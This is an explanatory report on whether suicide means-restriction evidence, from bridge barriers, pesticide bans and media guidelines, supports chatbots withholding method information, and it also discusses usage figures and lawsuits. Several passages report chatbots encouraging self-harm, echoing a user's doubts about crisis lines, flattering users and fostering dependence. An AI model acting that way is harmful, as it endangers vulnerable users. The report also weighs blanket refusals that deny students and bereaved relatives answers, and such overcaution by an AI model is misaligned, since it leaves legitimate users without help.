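# Applying means-restriction evidence from suicide prevention to chatbot response policies

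## The decisions a chatbot policy on suicide has to make

A chatbot policy on suicide determines how a system such as ChatGPT or Claude replies when a conversation touches on suicide: what it answers, what it withholds, what it offers instead, and how much earlier messages change the reply. Suicide prevention offers a model for deciding what to withhold. Governments and engineers have long made methods of suicide harder to reach, with pesticide bans, bridge barriers and smaller medicine packs, and few preventive measures have better evidence behind them. It is much less clear how much of that evidence applies to information as well as physical objects.

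Anyone reading this in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or call Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. The Find A Helpline directory lists services elsewhere.

A pharmacology student, a mother trying to understand the coroner's report on her son, and someone in danger may all ask a chatbot, in the same words, what too much of a common medicine does to the body. A pharmacist could look at the person, ask why they want to know, and take a minute over the answer. The chatbot has only the text, perhaps some earlier text, and a few seconds. Users' intentions are often "genuinely ambiguous", as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the tiny OpenAI group that reads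 disturbing chats cannot keep up with them, so human reviewers cannot be relied on to repair a bad reply afterwards.

Many people send the same words, so a rule about those words affects all of them. Much of the appeal of the analogy with a bridge barrier is that a barrier also affects everyone on the bridge, so nobody has to guess who is in danger. But a barrier only slightly obstructs a passing walker's view, while a refusal denies the student and the mother exactly what they came for, and the mother may feel accused.

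### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to a definite plan | Someone writes that they sometimes wish they would not wake up |
| Means restriction | Making a method of suicide harder to reach or less deadly for a whole population | A city puts a barrier on a bridge |
| Case fatality | The share of attempts by a given method that end in death | If 5 of every 100 attempts by some method end in death, its case fatality is 5% |
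| Method information | Information that would help someone choose, obtain or carry out a method of suicide | A comparison of methods |
| Refusal | A reply that withholds what the user asked for | The chatbot declines to make that comparison |
| Partial answer | A reply that gives the safe part of what the user asked for and withholds the rest | A student learns how a pesticide ban changed national suicide rates, without the names of products |
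| Redirection | Turning a conversation towards the person's distress, safety and sources of help | The chatbot asks whether the user is safe and offers a crisis line |
| Context tracking | Judging a message in the light of earlier messages, and sometimes of earlier conversations | A routine question about a medicine gets a different reply after the user has written of wanting to die |
| Model-level safeguards | Protections that training builds into the model itself | Training rewards the model for caring replies to people in crisis |
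| Product-level safeguards | Protections that an app adds around the model | A classifier, a small model that scans conversations, triggers a help banner |

Refusal and redirection are separate choices. A chatbot can refuse and say nothing more, or answer a harmless question and still ask how the person is. OpenAI says it combines them for the clearest cases by training ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, then steer towards safer responses and show local crisis resources.

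The line between model and product is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic lists its system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude sees before every conversation on Claude.ai, under model behaviour. Yet the app supplies that text, so by the definition above it is a product-level safeguard. Anthropic also runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. Those scores describe the model, and an auditor should not assume that they also describe the app. The difference also matters to any company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, since it gets the training but has to supply its own classifier and banner.

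### How many people raise suicide with a chatbot

The most direct figures are still those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and estimated from live traffic how often they occur. It warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimate substantially, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people who are not at risk. The post gives no error rates for the detector on live traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

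The 0.15% figure doesn't cover everyone who discusses suicide with ChatGPT. It leaves out people whose thoughts stop short of explicit planning or intent, and it should also leave out students, clinicians and bereaved relatives. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* converted the share into about 1.2 million people, but its headline describes a broader group than the one measured. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The same share would now be about 1.35 million people, but OpenAI did not give an updated share.

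Later work has mostly counted mental health conversations in general, and its estimates depend heavily on the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public corpus. When they required a real, identifiable person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When any mental health content was enough, 4.90% did, 23 times as many. In a check against human ratings of 370 conversations, about a third of those the classifier flagged were false alarms. The study counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counts weekly users or messages, so the similarity between the study's 0.21% and OpenAI's 0.15% is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other.

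Surveys can include people whose chats researchers cannot read. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. After weighting to match the US population, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3% had told nobody. Estimates for adults vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%.

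None of these surveys asked specifically about suicide. Heo, McBride and colleagues wrote in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (August 2026) that the rate at which people intend to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot was still unknown. Their own study of 58 people, all with clinically significant depression or anxiety, was far too small to estimate a national rate.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. The study covered conversations that fed delusions, so we probably can't infer much about ordinary use from these rates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, reports a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7%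 said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on the adolescents' recollections, and there were no transcripts to check them against.

### The lawsuits

The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, and other families followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, also sued, and her lawyers counted 18 similar cases already in a coordinated proceeding in California (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Carrier alleges that her daughter, who died by suicide at 24, told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review, and that the chatbot first recommended crisis lines and later echoed her daughter's doubts about them. OpenAI called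 the situation heartbreaking and said that the version her daughter used is no longer available and that it has kept strengthening its responses with advice from mental health experts. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. In one, the family of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him a good life was out of reach. In February OpenAI had asked the public to reserve judgment on the litigation, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

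State governments have relied on consumer protection law. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users, among other things, and several states subpoenaed the company over user safety the same month, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also claim that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence and that the company misled parents,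 according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits and parental controls.

### From bridges to replies

The argument that a chatbot should withhold method information because means restriction works has four links:

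1. Restricting physical access to means saves lives.
2. Restricting information about methods works in a similar way.
3. A chatbot's reply adds something that other sources do not.
4. Withholding that reply does not drive people away from help.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. If information restriction does not work, or if a chatbot adds nothing to what a search engine already supplies, then refusing does not help the person in danger and still denies the student and the bereaved mother answers. If refusal drives people away from help, it harms the person the rule is meant to protect.

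The evidence on physical access is the strongest of the four, with effects large enough that some national suicide rates fell after a restriction. Information is a harder case because blocking one source leaves the same facts available from many others. Surveys of people who look for such information cannot settle how much it matters. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a UK survey of patients with suicidal thoughts in the past year, 35.0% of those who had used the internet in connection with suicide had such thoughts daily or almost daily, compared with 17.9% of the rest. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether searching deepened the thoughts or people with worse thoughts searched more.

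Part of what a chatbot adds is convenience. Unlike a static page, it can gather scattered facts, fit them to one person's situation and answer follow-up questions. But much of what the plaintiffs allege has little to do with facts. They describe flattery, dependence, agreement with hopeless thoughts and, in the 15-year-old's case, extended philosophical talk. A policy based only on means-restriction evidence, such as studies of bridge barriers and medicine pack sizes, would not address these problems, which could persist even if the chatbot withheld all method information.

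The last link has the least direct evidence, and there are reasons to doubt it. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for support. Most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people, and the more acute their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Some users may confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Among the UK patients, however, 87.8% of those who had used the internet in connection with suicide had told someone about their thoughts, against 72.8% of those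 who had not, so looking for such material online does not by itself mean that a person is out of reach. But these patients were already in touch with services.

None of these studies tracked what people did after a chatbot refused to answer them. Carrier's suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically. That would protect users only if most of them then went to someone better able to help.

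## What restricting physical access to means has achieved

Of the four claims, only the first has decades of national death statistics behind it. The usual account of why physical restriction saves lives has four steps:

1. Many suicidal crises are short.
2. In a crisis, people tend to use a method that is within reach, or one they already have in mind.
3. Methods differ greatly in case fatality, so a person who turns to a less deadly one is more likely to survive.
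4. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

If these steps hold, a restriction can save someone's life without changing how they feel. The crisis may pass before they find another method, or they may survive the method they use instead.

### How long a crisis lasts

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from interviews with survivors. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Thirty-nine (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first current thought of suicide and the attempt, and 74.4% said the same of the time between the decision and the attempt.

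Researchers elsewhere have also found short intervals, though they measured different things. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among Indian survivors, with about a quarter taking more than two hours. Ayehu, Solomon and Lemma (2017), in *Socio-demographic characteristics, clinical profile and prevalence of existing mental illness*, measured only the time between decision and attempt, which 31% of their 96 Ethiopian patients reported was under five minutes. In one of the studies reviewed in *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, 74% of people acted within four hours of deciding. The largest sample was 2,274 emergency patients in Japan, studied by Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*. Suicidal thoughts had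 begun on the day of the attempt for 59.7% of these patients, two to seven days before for 21.6%, and earlier for 18.6%.

Some researchers think these figures mislead. Lennon (2019), in *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, argues that people who die by suicide have premeditated for weeks, months or even years. Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, argue that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive", because it is too frightening and painful to undertake without forethought. *What Role Does Impulsivity Play in Suicide?*, a summary of their work by the Military Suicide Research Consortium, a US research group, adds that attempts tended to be less lethal when people had spent less time thinking about them.

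The survivor studies give this objection some support. Deisenhammer's patients who took longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of intent to die, averaging 17.2 against 13.1. In Otsuka's sample, 3.3% of those whose thoughts had begun more than a week earlier died, compared with 1.2% of those whose thoughts began the same day. Otsuka's group also excluded 544 patients because nobody could establish when their suicidal thoughts had started. Of those patients, 52 died, compared with 36 of the patients who were classified. So for most of the people who died, the time from thought to act is unknown, and interviews with survivors can't supply it.

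Other evidence for long planning is weaker than it looks, because much of it concerns temperament. Anestis and colleagues found only a small association between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. But the Austrian patients' impulsiveness scores had no relation to how quickly they acted, so a calm and careful person can apparently have a suicidal crisis that lasts ten minutes. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths* (Sanz-Gomez, Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with relatives to sort 391 suicide deaths in Seville into three groups. The largest group, 178 people and almost all men, had low impulsivity and high intent. Most had never made an attempt before, and they had told others little about their intentions. The grouping suggests deliberate acts, but it doesn't show how long anyone had been planning.

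The two views are also easier to reconcile than they seem. The Austrian interviewers timed the current crisis, but 54 of their 82 patients had attempted suicide before, so few can have been new to suicidal thoughts. Someone may live with such thoughts for years and still move from thought to act within minutes. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 survivors described a sudden decision, and interviews showed that they still had doubts beforehand. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide*, written from clinical experience, takes the middle position that some deaths follow within minutes of a decision and others follow long, secret preparation. Restriction probably helps people in the first group most, but it may also help those in the second if their plan depends on a particular method or place.

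### What is within reach, and who survives

Suicide methods differ between countries partly because people have access to different means. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) notes that firearms account for more than half of suicide deaths in the United States, while pesticide poisoning is common in farming areas of poorer countries. Within the United States, people who own firearms have 4.8 times the odds of dying by suicide, according to research cited in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021). Owners may also differ from non-owners in ways that affect their risk, so ownership may not explain the whole gap.

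At frequently used public sites in Australia, by contrast, more than 70% of people who died lived over 5 km away, according to earlier work cited by Too, Shin and colleagues (2025) in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*. Too and colleagues suggest that such a place has a reputation or a personal meaning, and that other places, even nearer ones, may not come to mind. A method can therefore be hard to replace because it is convenient or because the person is attached to it, and restricting access can work in either case.

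*Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* proposes that a lack of immediate access may keep a person from deciding on suicide, and may also stop someone who has decided from acting. If that's right, counting only the people whom a barrier physically stops would understate its effect.

Case fatality matters because most suicide attempts are not fatal. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite estimates that attempts outnumber deaths by 10 to 25 times, which implies an average case fatality of between 4% and 10%, though the risk varies widely by method. The clearest evidence that a method's deadliness matters comes from countries that replaced toxic household gas with a safer gas. People still had gas at home, but deaths by this method nearly disappeared in several countries. In West Germany, the rate fell by 97% between 1963 and 1976.

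For the fourth step, Deisenhammer and colleagues cite a figure of 2% of survivors dying by suicide within a year. Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, cite a study of 29,571 hospital visits for self-harm in which fewer than one patient in 200 died by suicide in the next six months. Both figures are low, but they cover a year at most, and the people they describe remain at much higher risk than the general population. Beezhold and colleagues quote an estimate of more than 50 times the general population's risk over the following year.

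Survivors' accounts are consistent with this. Of Ayehu's patients, 88.5% were glad to be alive. Two thirds of them also said the attempt had been a cry for help and that they had not meant to die, so their relief is less surprising than it would be in people with firm intent. Eight of the nine who felt angry at surviving had wanted to die.

### Results by class of measure

In December 2025, Steeg and colleagues published an umbrella review (a review of systematic reviews) of this literature, covering 20 reviews of 179 separate studies from 32 countries. On a standard quality checklist, 12 of the 20 reviews rated critically low, the bottom grade, given for two or more critical weaknesses. The most common weaknesses were failing to register a protocol in advance and failing to list excluded studies with reasons. Four of the 12 appeared before, or within two years of, the launch of the register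 that reviewers now use, so nobody could have expected them to register. A low grade therefore means that readers can't check how the reviewers chose their studies, not that the conclusions are wrong. A deeper problem is that nearly all the original studies are observational, because governments do not randomly assign bridge barriers or pesticide laws.

**Barriers at jumping sites** have the largest measured effects. The best-rated review pooled 12 studies and gave a rate ratio of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), meaning the rate was 91% lower after barriers were installed than before. A pooled analysis by Too and colleagues, based on a somewhat different set of studies, also gave 0.09. Using only the four studies that allowed for population size gave 0.18, an 82% fall. Nine of the ten reviews that examined barriers concluded that they work, but the ten draw on just 22 original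 studies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations. All the studies come from high-income countries. Only one reported results separately by sex, and it found a reduction among men but not among women.

Doors along railway platform edges also reduced deaths at the stations that had them, with no sign that deaths shifted to other stations. The evidence comes from a handful of networks.

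A recent example is the safety net completed on a Californian bridge in January 2024. Deaths by suicide at the bridge averaged 2.48 a month from 2000 to mid-2018 and 1.83 a month while crews were installing the net. In the first year after completion they averaged 0.67 a month, 73% below the original rate, according to a summary that BMJ Group published in March 2025. That is about 8 deaths in a year, compared with about 30 at the old rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The net may not explain the whole fall, because bridge staff and volunteers also intervened more often, 11 times a month after the work ended compared with 8.22 before it began. The study had only one year of data after completion and did not measure whether deaths rose elsewhere.

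**Pesticide bans** have the strongest evidence of lowering national suicide rates. In the higher-quality studies in a highly rated review, bans lowered pesticide suicides by about 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. After Sri Lanka banned several pesticides between 2008 and 2011, its pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 in four years, and its overall rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3. The rate for other methods hardly changed, so almost all of the reduction appeared in the total. In South Korea, the pesticide suicide rate fell by 2.6 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2013, but the overall rate fell by 4.6. A ban can't explain the additional decline, so something else was also lowering suicide there.

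Rules that stop short of a ban have been less effective. Some governments let people with an occupational licence keep buying the pesticides, and Lim and colleagues found that this reduced deaths less often than bans did. A review of regulations that limited access without banning products included only one adequately sized study, which found no evidence that pesticide self-poisoning fell.

The United Kingdom introduced smaller painkiller packs in 1998. In five of six studies, hospital admissions for self-poisoning then fell by 11% to 31%. Early findings on deaths were mixed, partly because researchers had followed the change for only a year or two. Later work is more favourable. Lim and colleagues calculated that suicides involving the restricted painkiller fell by 40% in England and Wales, while suicides by other methods barely changed. Withdrawing a dangerous medicine altogether has reduced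 deaths from that medicine by more.

**Firearm laws** have weaker evidence than their prominence in the debate suggests. Steeg and colleagues found small effects and serious weaknesses in the studies' methods. Most of the studies are American, data on gun ownership are poor, and a household may own several guns, so limiting new purchases can leave existing guns in place. *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* applied a stricter standard, including only the 36 studies that had a comparison group over the same period. Stricter firearm laws were associated with at most a small reduction in suicide deaths, and the results for other suicide methods were limited, mixed or inconclusive. Requiring a comparison group excludes simple before-and-after comparisons, which provide much of the evidence for barriers and bans.

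Studies of gun ownership are more encouraging than studies of gun laws. Lim and colleagues cite research in which a 10% fall in ownership was associated with a 4.2% fall in firearm suicides and a 2.5% fall in all suicides. Firearms account for slightly more than half of American suicides, so if nobody switched methods, a 4.2% fall in firearm suicides should lower the total by a little over 2%. The observed fall was about that size, so there is no sign that many people switched. The difficulty seems to be writing a law that reduces how many people have a gun at hand.

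Beezhold and colleagues object more broadly that decades of prevention appear to have achieved very little, since the UK suicide rate was 10.9 per 100,000 in 1996 and 11.4 in 2023. But most single restrictions have too small an effect to show up in a national rate. England and Wales recorded 4,830 suicides in 1997, of which 149 involved the restricted painkiller. Cutting those deaths by 40% would prevent about 60 a year, just over 1% of the total, and ordinary year-to-year variation would hide the change. Frequently used sites account for about 1% of suicides in Australia, so even perfect barriers at all of them would barely change the national figure. Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka could have a visible effect on the national rate because pesticides accounted for nearly half of all suicides there. A flat national rate shows that a country hasn't solved the problem, but not whether a particular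 barrier or pack limit saved lives.

### Displacement to other places

Opponents of bridge barriers often argue that people will go elsewhere, and an earlier meta-analysis gave them some support. Deaths by jumping fell by 86% at protected sites but rose by 44% at nearby ones, for a net fall of 28%. Steeg and colleagues cite the 44% rise as a reason to keep monitoring nearby sites.

Too and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier analysis, have since revised its findings using more studies. Their review came out in June 2025, after Steeg's team finished its searches. The ratios below compare deaths after a restriction with deaths before it, in places where the restriction was the only measure.

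| Where or how people died | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| By the same method, anywhere in the study area | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
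| By any method | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

They trace the earlier 44% increase elsewhere mainly to one study of a barrier in a Canadian city. When the same researchers later added more years, including periods of both heavy and light media coverage of the site, the increase disappeared. Short follow-up can therefore mislead, because an early rise or fall may be temporary.

The new figures make large-scale displacement unlikely but don't exclude a modest amount. Only six studies had data on nearby sites, and the interval for those sites extends to a 38% increase. Results for sites of a different or unspecified type are harder to interpret. The pooled ratio suggests a 19% rise, but total deaths divided by total years of observation fell by about 13%. The pooled model gives smaller studies more influence than their number of deaths would, and results varied widely between studies, so neither figure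 deserves much weight.

Sceptics will notice the last row, where Too and colleagues found no clear change in total suicides. They think the method used at these sites is too uncommon for its decline to show in the total, and give 5% as its typical share. If so, a 23% fall in that method would lower all suicides by about 1%, far inside the margin of error. The result is therefore consistent both with barriers saving lives overall and with everyone switching to another method. The fall in deaths by the same method is much firmer evidence, since that count includes deaths at every other site where people might have gone instead.

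### Substitution of other methods

Gas detoxification is the hardest test for means restriction, because deaths by other methods often rose afterwards. Lim and colleagues found that gas suicides fell in all 13 countries they studied, but suicides by other methods rose by 25% to 66% in eight of them: England, Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Belgium, West Germany, Japan and Australia. Suicides by other methods fell in Switzerland and Denmark and did not change clearly in the remaining three countries.

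We can use the rates that Lim and colleagues collected to estimate how much of the increase switching methods could explain. The table shows changes in deaths per 100,000 people. The middle column excludes gas deaths, and the last column shows the change in the overall rate.

| Country and period | Gas | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.65 | +0.65 | −8.00 |
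| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.00 | +3.06 | −0.94 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.36 | +3.42 | +2.06 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | −2.17 | +4.47 | +2.30 |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | −0.78 | +2.45 | +1.67 |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | −0.47 | +3.43 | +2.96 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.61 | +5.93 | +5.32 |

In Belgium, suicides by other methods rose by almost ten times as much as gas suicides fell. Even if everyone who would have died by gas had died another way, they would account for only about a tenth of that rise. Switching from gas could explain at most a seventh of the rise in Japan and less than half of it in the Netherlands and West Germany. Suicide must have been increasing in these countries for other reasons. Lim and colleagues point out that other means were becoming easier to obtain in the same decades.

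Scotland's figures are a challenge to means restriction, because suicides by other methods rose by about three quarters as much as gas suicides fell. Widespread switching would produce this pattern, but so would a background increase in suicides by other methods. In England and Wales, total suicides fell by a third and suicides by other methods hardly changed, which suggests little switching. Even there, the result depends on the years chosen. Lim's standard comparison, which drew on a different study, put the increase in other methods at 28%.

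To test for substitution across all kinds of poison, Lim and colleagues plotted the change in the restricted method against the change in other methods for 29 restrictions. If people had fully switched, they would expect a slope of −1, because each fall in one would be matched by a rise in the other. The slope was −0.06, with a confidence interval of −0.25 to 0.14, but this is weaker evidence against switching than it looks. They used the change in other methods as the predictor, and it varied much more than the change in the restricted poison, for many unrelated reasons. Noise in a predictor flattens a slope, so even complete switching would have produced a slope much shallower than −1. The country-by-country comparison is more informative because it puts an upper limit on how many deaths switching could have caused.

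Slow substitution is harder to rule out. Beezhold and colleagues cite a Finnish study covering 43 years in which people gradually turned to other methods after several restrictions. Lim's comparisons stopped at five years for pesticides and medicines and ten for gases, so they could have missed a shift that took decades. In Taiwan, pesticide suicides fell by 67% between 1987 and 2010, but the overall suicide rate fell only until 1993, then rose and ended higher than in 1987. Unemployment also rose during the 1990s, and over so long a period it is very difficult to say what would have happened without the restriction. Evaluations of chatbot policies also have to separate a policy's effect from a trend that was already under way, which is a problem for time-series methods.

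### How many deaths a restriction averts

Suppose a restriction stops 100 people from attempting suicide by method A, which has a case fatality of 60%. The alternative, method B, has a case fatality of 10%. The methods are unnamed and the figures are invented.

Without the restriction, 60 of the 100 people die. With it, half switch to method B and the other half make no attempt. Of the 50 who switch, 5 die. The restriction averts 55 deaths, even though half of the people still make an attempt.

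In general, if *N* is the number of people stopped, *s* the share who switch, and *a* and *b* the case fatalities of the two methods, then

deaths averted = *N* × (*a* − *s* × *b*)

The result depends at least as much on how deadly the alternative is as on how many people switch:

| Share who switch | Deaths averted if B's case fatality is 10% | Deaths averted if B's case fatality is 60% |
|---|---|---|
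| None | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 55 | 30 |
| All | 50 | 0 |

The restriction averts 50 deaths even if everyone switches to a much less deadly method, but if the alternative is equally deadly, the number of deaths averted depends on how many people don't switch. This is why Lim and colleagues conclude that restriction does the most good when the method is both common and highly lethal.

The formula can also give a negative answer. Suppose a government restricts method B, the less deadly one, and half of the people it stops turn to method A. Deaths rise from 10 to 30, so the restriction causes 20 more deaths. Here it starts to do harm once more than one in six of the people it stops switch to method A. A policy that restricts a less deadly method without checking what people will use instead could therefore increase deaths.

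The example also shows why death statistics are a poor guide to how many people switch methods. Half of the people in the first scenario switched, but method B caused only 5 extra deaths, compared with the 60 that method A would have caused. A researcher looking at national figures would see almost no increase in deaths by other methods and might conclude that hardly anyone had switched, even if many people had tried those methods and survived. The survivors still needed hospital treatment, and some suffered lasting injury, which is a reason to count attempts as well as deaths.

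The calculation overstates the benefit if some of the people who made no attempt die by suicide later. If 5 of those 50 did, the restriction would have averted 50 deaths instead of 55. More importantly, *N* counts only the people whom a restriction stops. A rule that leaves the same item on sale next door stops hardly anybody, however deadly the method. For a chatbot, *N* is the number of people in danger who would not have found the same facts elsewhere, and researchers cannot estimate that from studies of bridges or pesticides.

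## Whether restricting information about methods works too

When a chatbot withholds information about suicide methods, people's access to the physical means doesn't change. The second step in the argument, that restricting information works similarly to restricting means, therefore needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from news reporting, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. Studies of the internet are newer and weaker.

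### News reports of a celebrity's death

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage, over periods of up to two months. After the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, 14 studies). When the reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, 11 studies). General reporting on suicide showed no clear effect (five studies).

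The 30% doesn't directly measure the effect of method information, because none of the studies compared coverage that mentioned the method with coverage that left it out. The two figures also don't quite fit an explanation based on information alone. If every extra death had been by the celebrity's method, a 30% rise in that method would raise the total by 13% only if it accounted for 43% of all suicides. Where it accounts for less, some of the extra deaths probably involved other methods, and knowing how the celebrity died can't explain those. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that readers also identify with the person, and that heavy coverage makes suicide seem a normal response to difficulty. A chatbot rule about method information would affect neither of these.

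The study designs cannot prove cause, and results varied widely between studies. Small studies that found no effect also seem to be missing from the 13% estimate, though not from the 30% one. In *Suicide and the media*, an editorial published alongside the review, Gunnell and Biddle (2020) accept that averaging such different studies may mislead. They still take the average seriously, because a 13% rise would mean about 70 extra deaths in the United Kingdom in a month. They argue that reporting makes a method "cognitively available", meaning it comes to mind as an option, and that a reader can then look it up. On the day the details of one celebrity's death came out, visits to an online encyclopedia's page about the method rose sixfold.

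The flat result for general reporting offers limited reassurance. The rate ratio for suicides was 1.002 for each additional article, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.008. If the effect compounds with each article, a burst of 20 articles could be associated with anything from a 6% fall to a 17% rise in suicides. The studies also combined stories about methods with stories about recovery, which may have opposite effects.

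### A method that newspapers made known

The 30% covers only methods that were already fairly common, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out studies of newly emerging ones. Yet information should matter most where people don't already have it. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) examined such a case in Hong Kong. In November 1998, local newspapers described in detail a method that had never been publicised there. Within two years it was the second most common method in the city, and it accounted for about a fifth of all suicides between 1998 and 2005. People already had access to the physical means, so this is the reverse of gas detoxification, where access changed and people's knowledge stayed the same.

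The case is good evidence that information can change which method people use, but weaker evidence about whether it changes how many people die. Deaths by other methods seemed to fall while the new method was spreading, which suggests that some people switched. Later, deaths by the new method and deaths by other methods rose and fell in a similar pattern.

Cheng and colleagues also matched 6,958 deaths with 6,308 newspaper articles, nearly all about people who were not famous. Each article about the new method was followed on average by 0.56 further deaths by that method, and each article about other methods by 0.50 deaths by other methods, mostly within a day or two. Taken literally, these figures would mean that newspaper articles caused about 3,300 deaths, nearly half the total, which is hard to believe. A bad week probably produces both more deaths and more stories, and the model's adjustments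 for divorce, unemployment and property prices would not remove that effect. The direction of the result still counts against the idea that only celebrity stories matter.

### Guidelines for journalists

If method descriptions in the news cause deaths, persuading journalists to leave them out should prevent some of those deaths. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting, suicides or both before and after guidelines came out.

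Journalists did change what they wrote. The share of stories that left out the method rose by a third (risk ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53, 12 studies). The practical effect depends on the starting share. If 60% of stories had left the method out, the increase would bring that to 80% and halve the share that described it. If only 30% had, the increase would bring that to 40%, and most stories would still describe the method.

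Only three of the studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Austria had the largest reduction, most evident in regions where journalists and the guidelines' developers worked closely together. The Canadian guidelines did less well, which Scotti Requena and colleagues attribute partly to opposition from some journalists. They conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That is plausible, but these results don't establish it because the interval includes an 11% rise.

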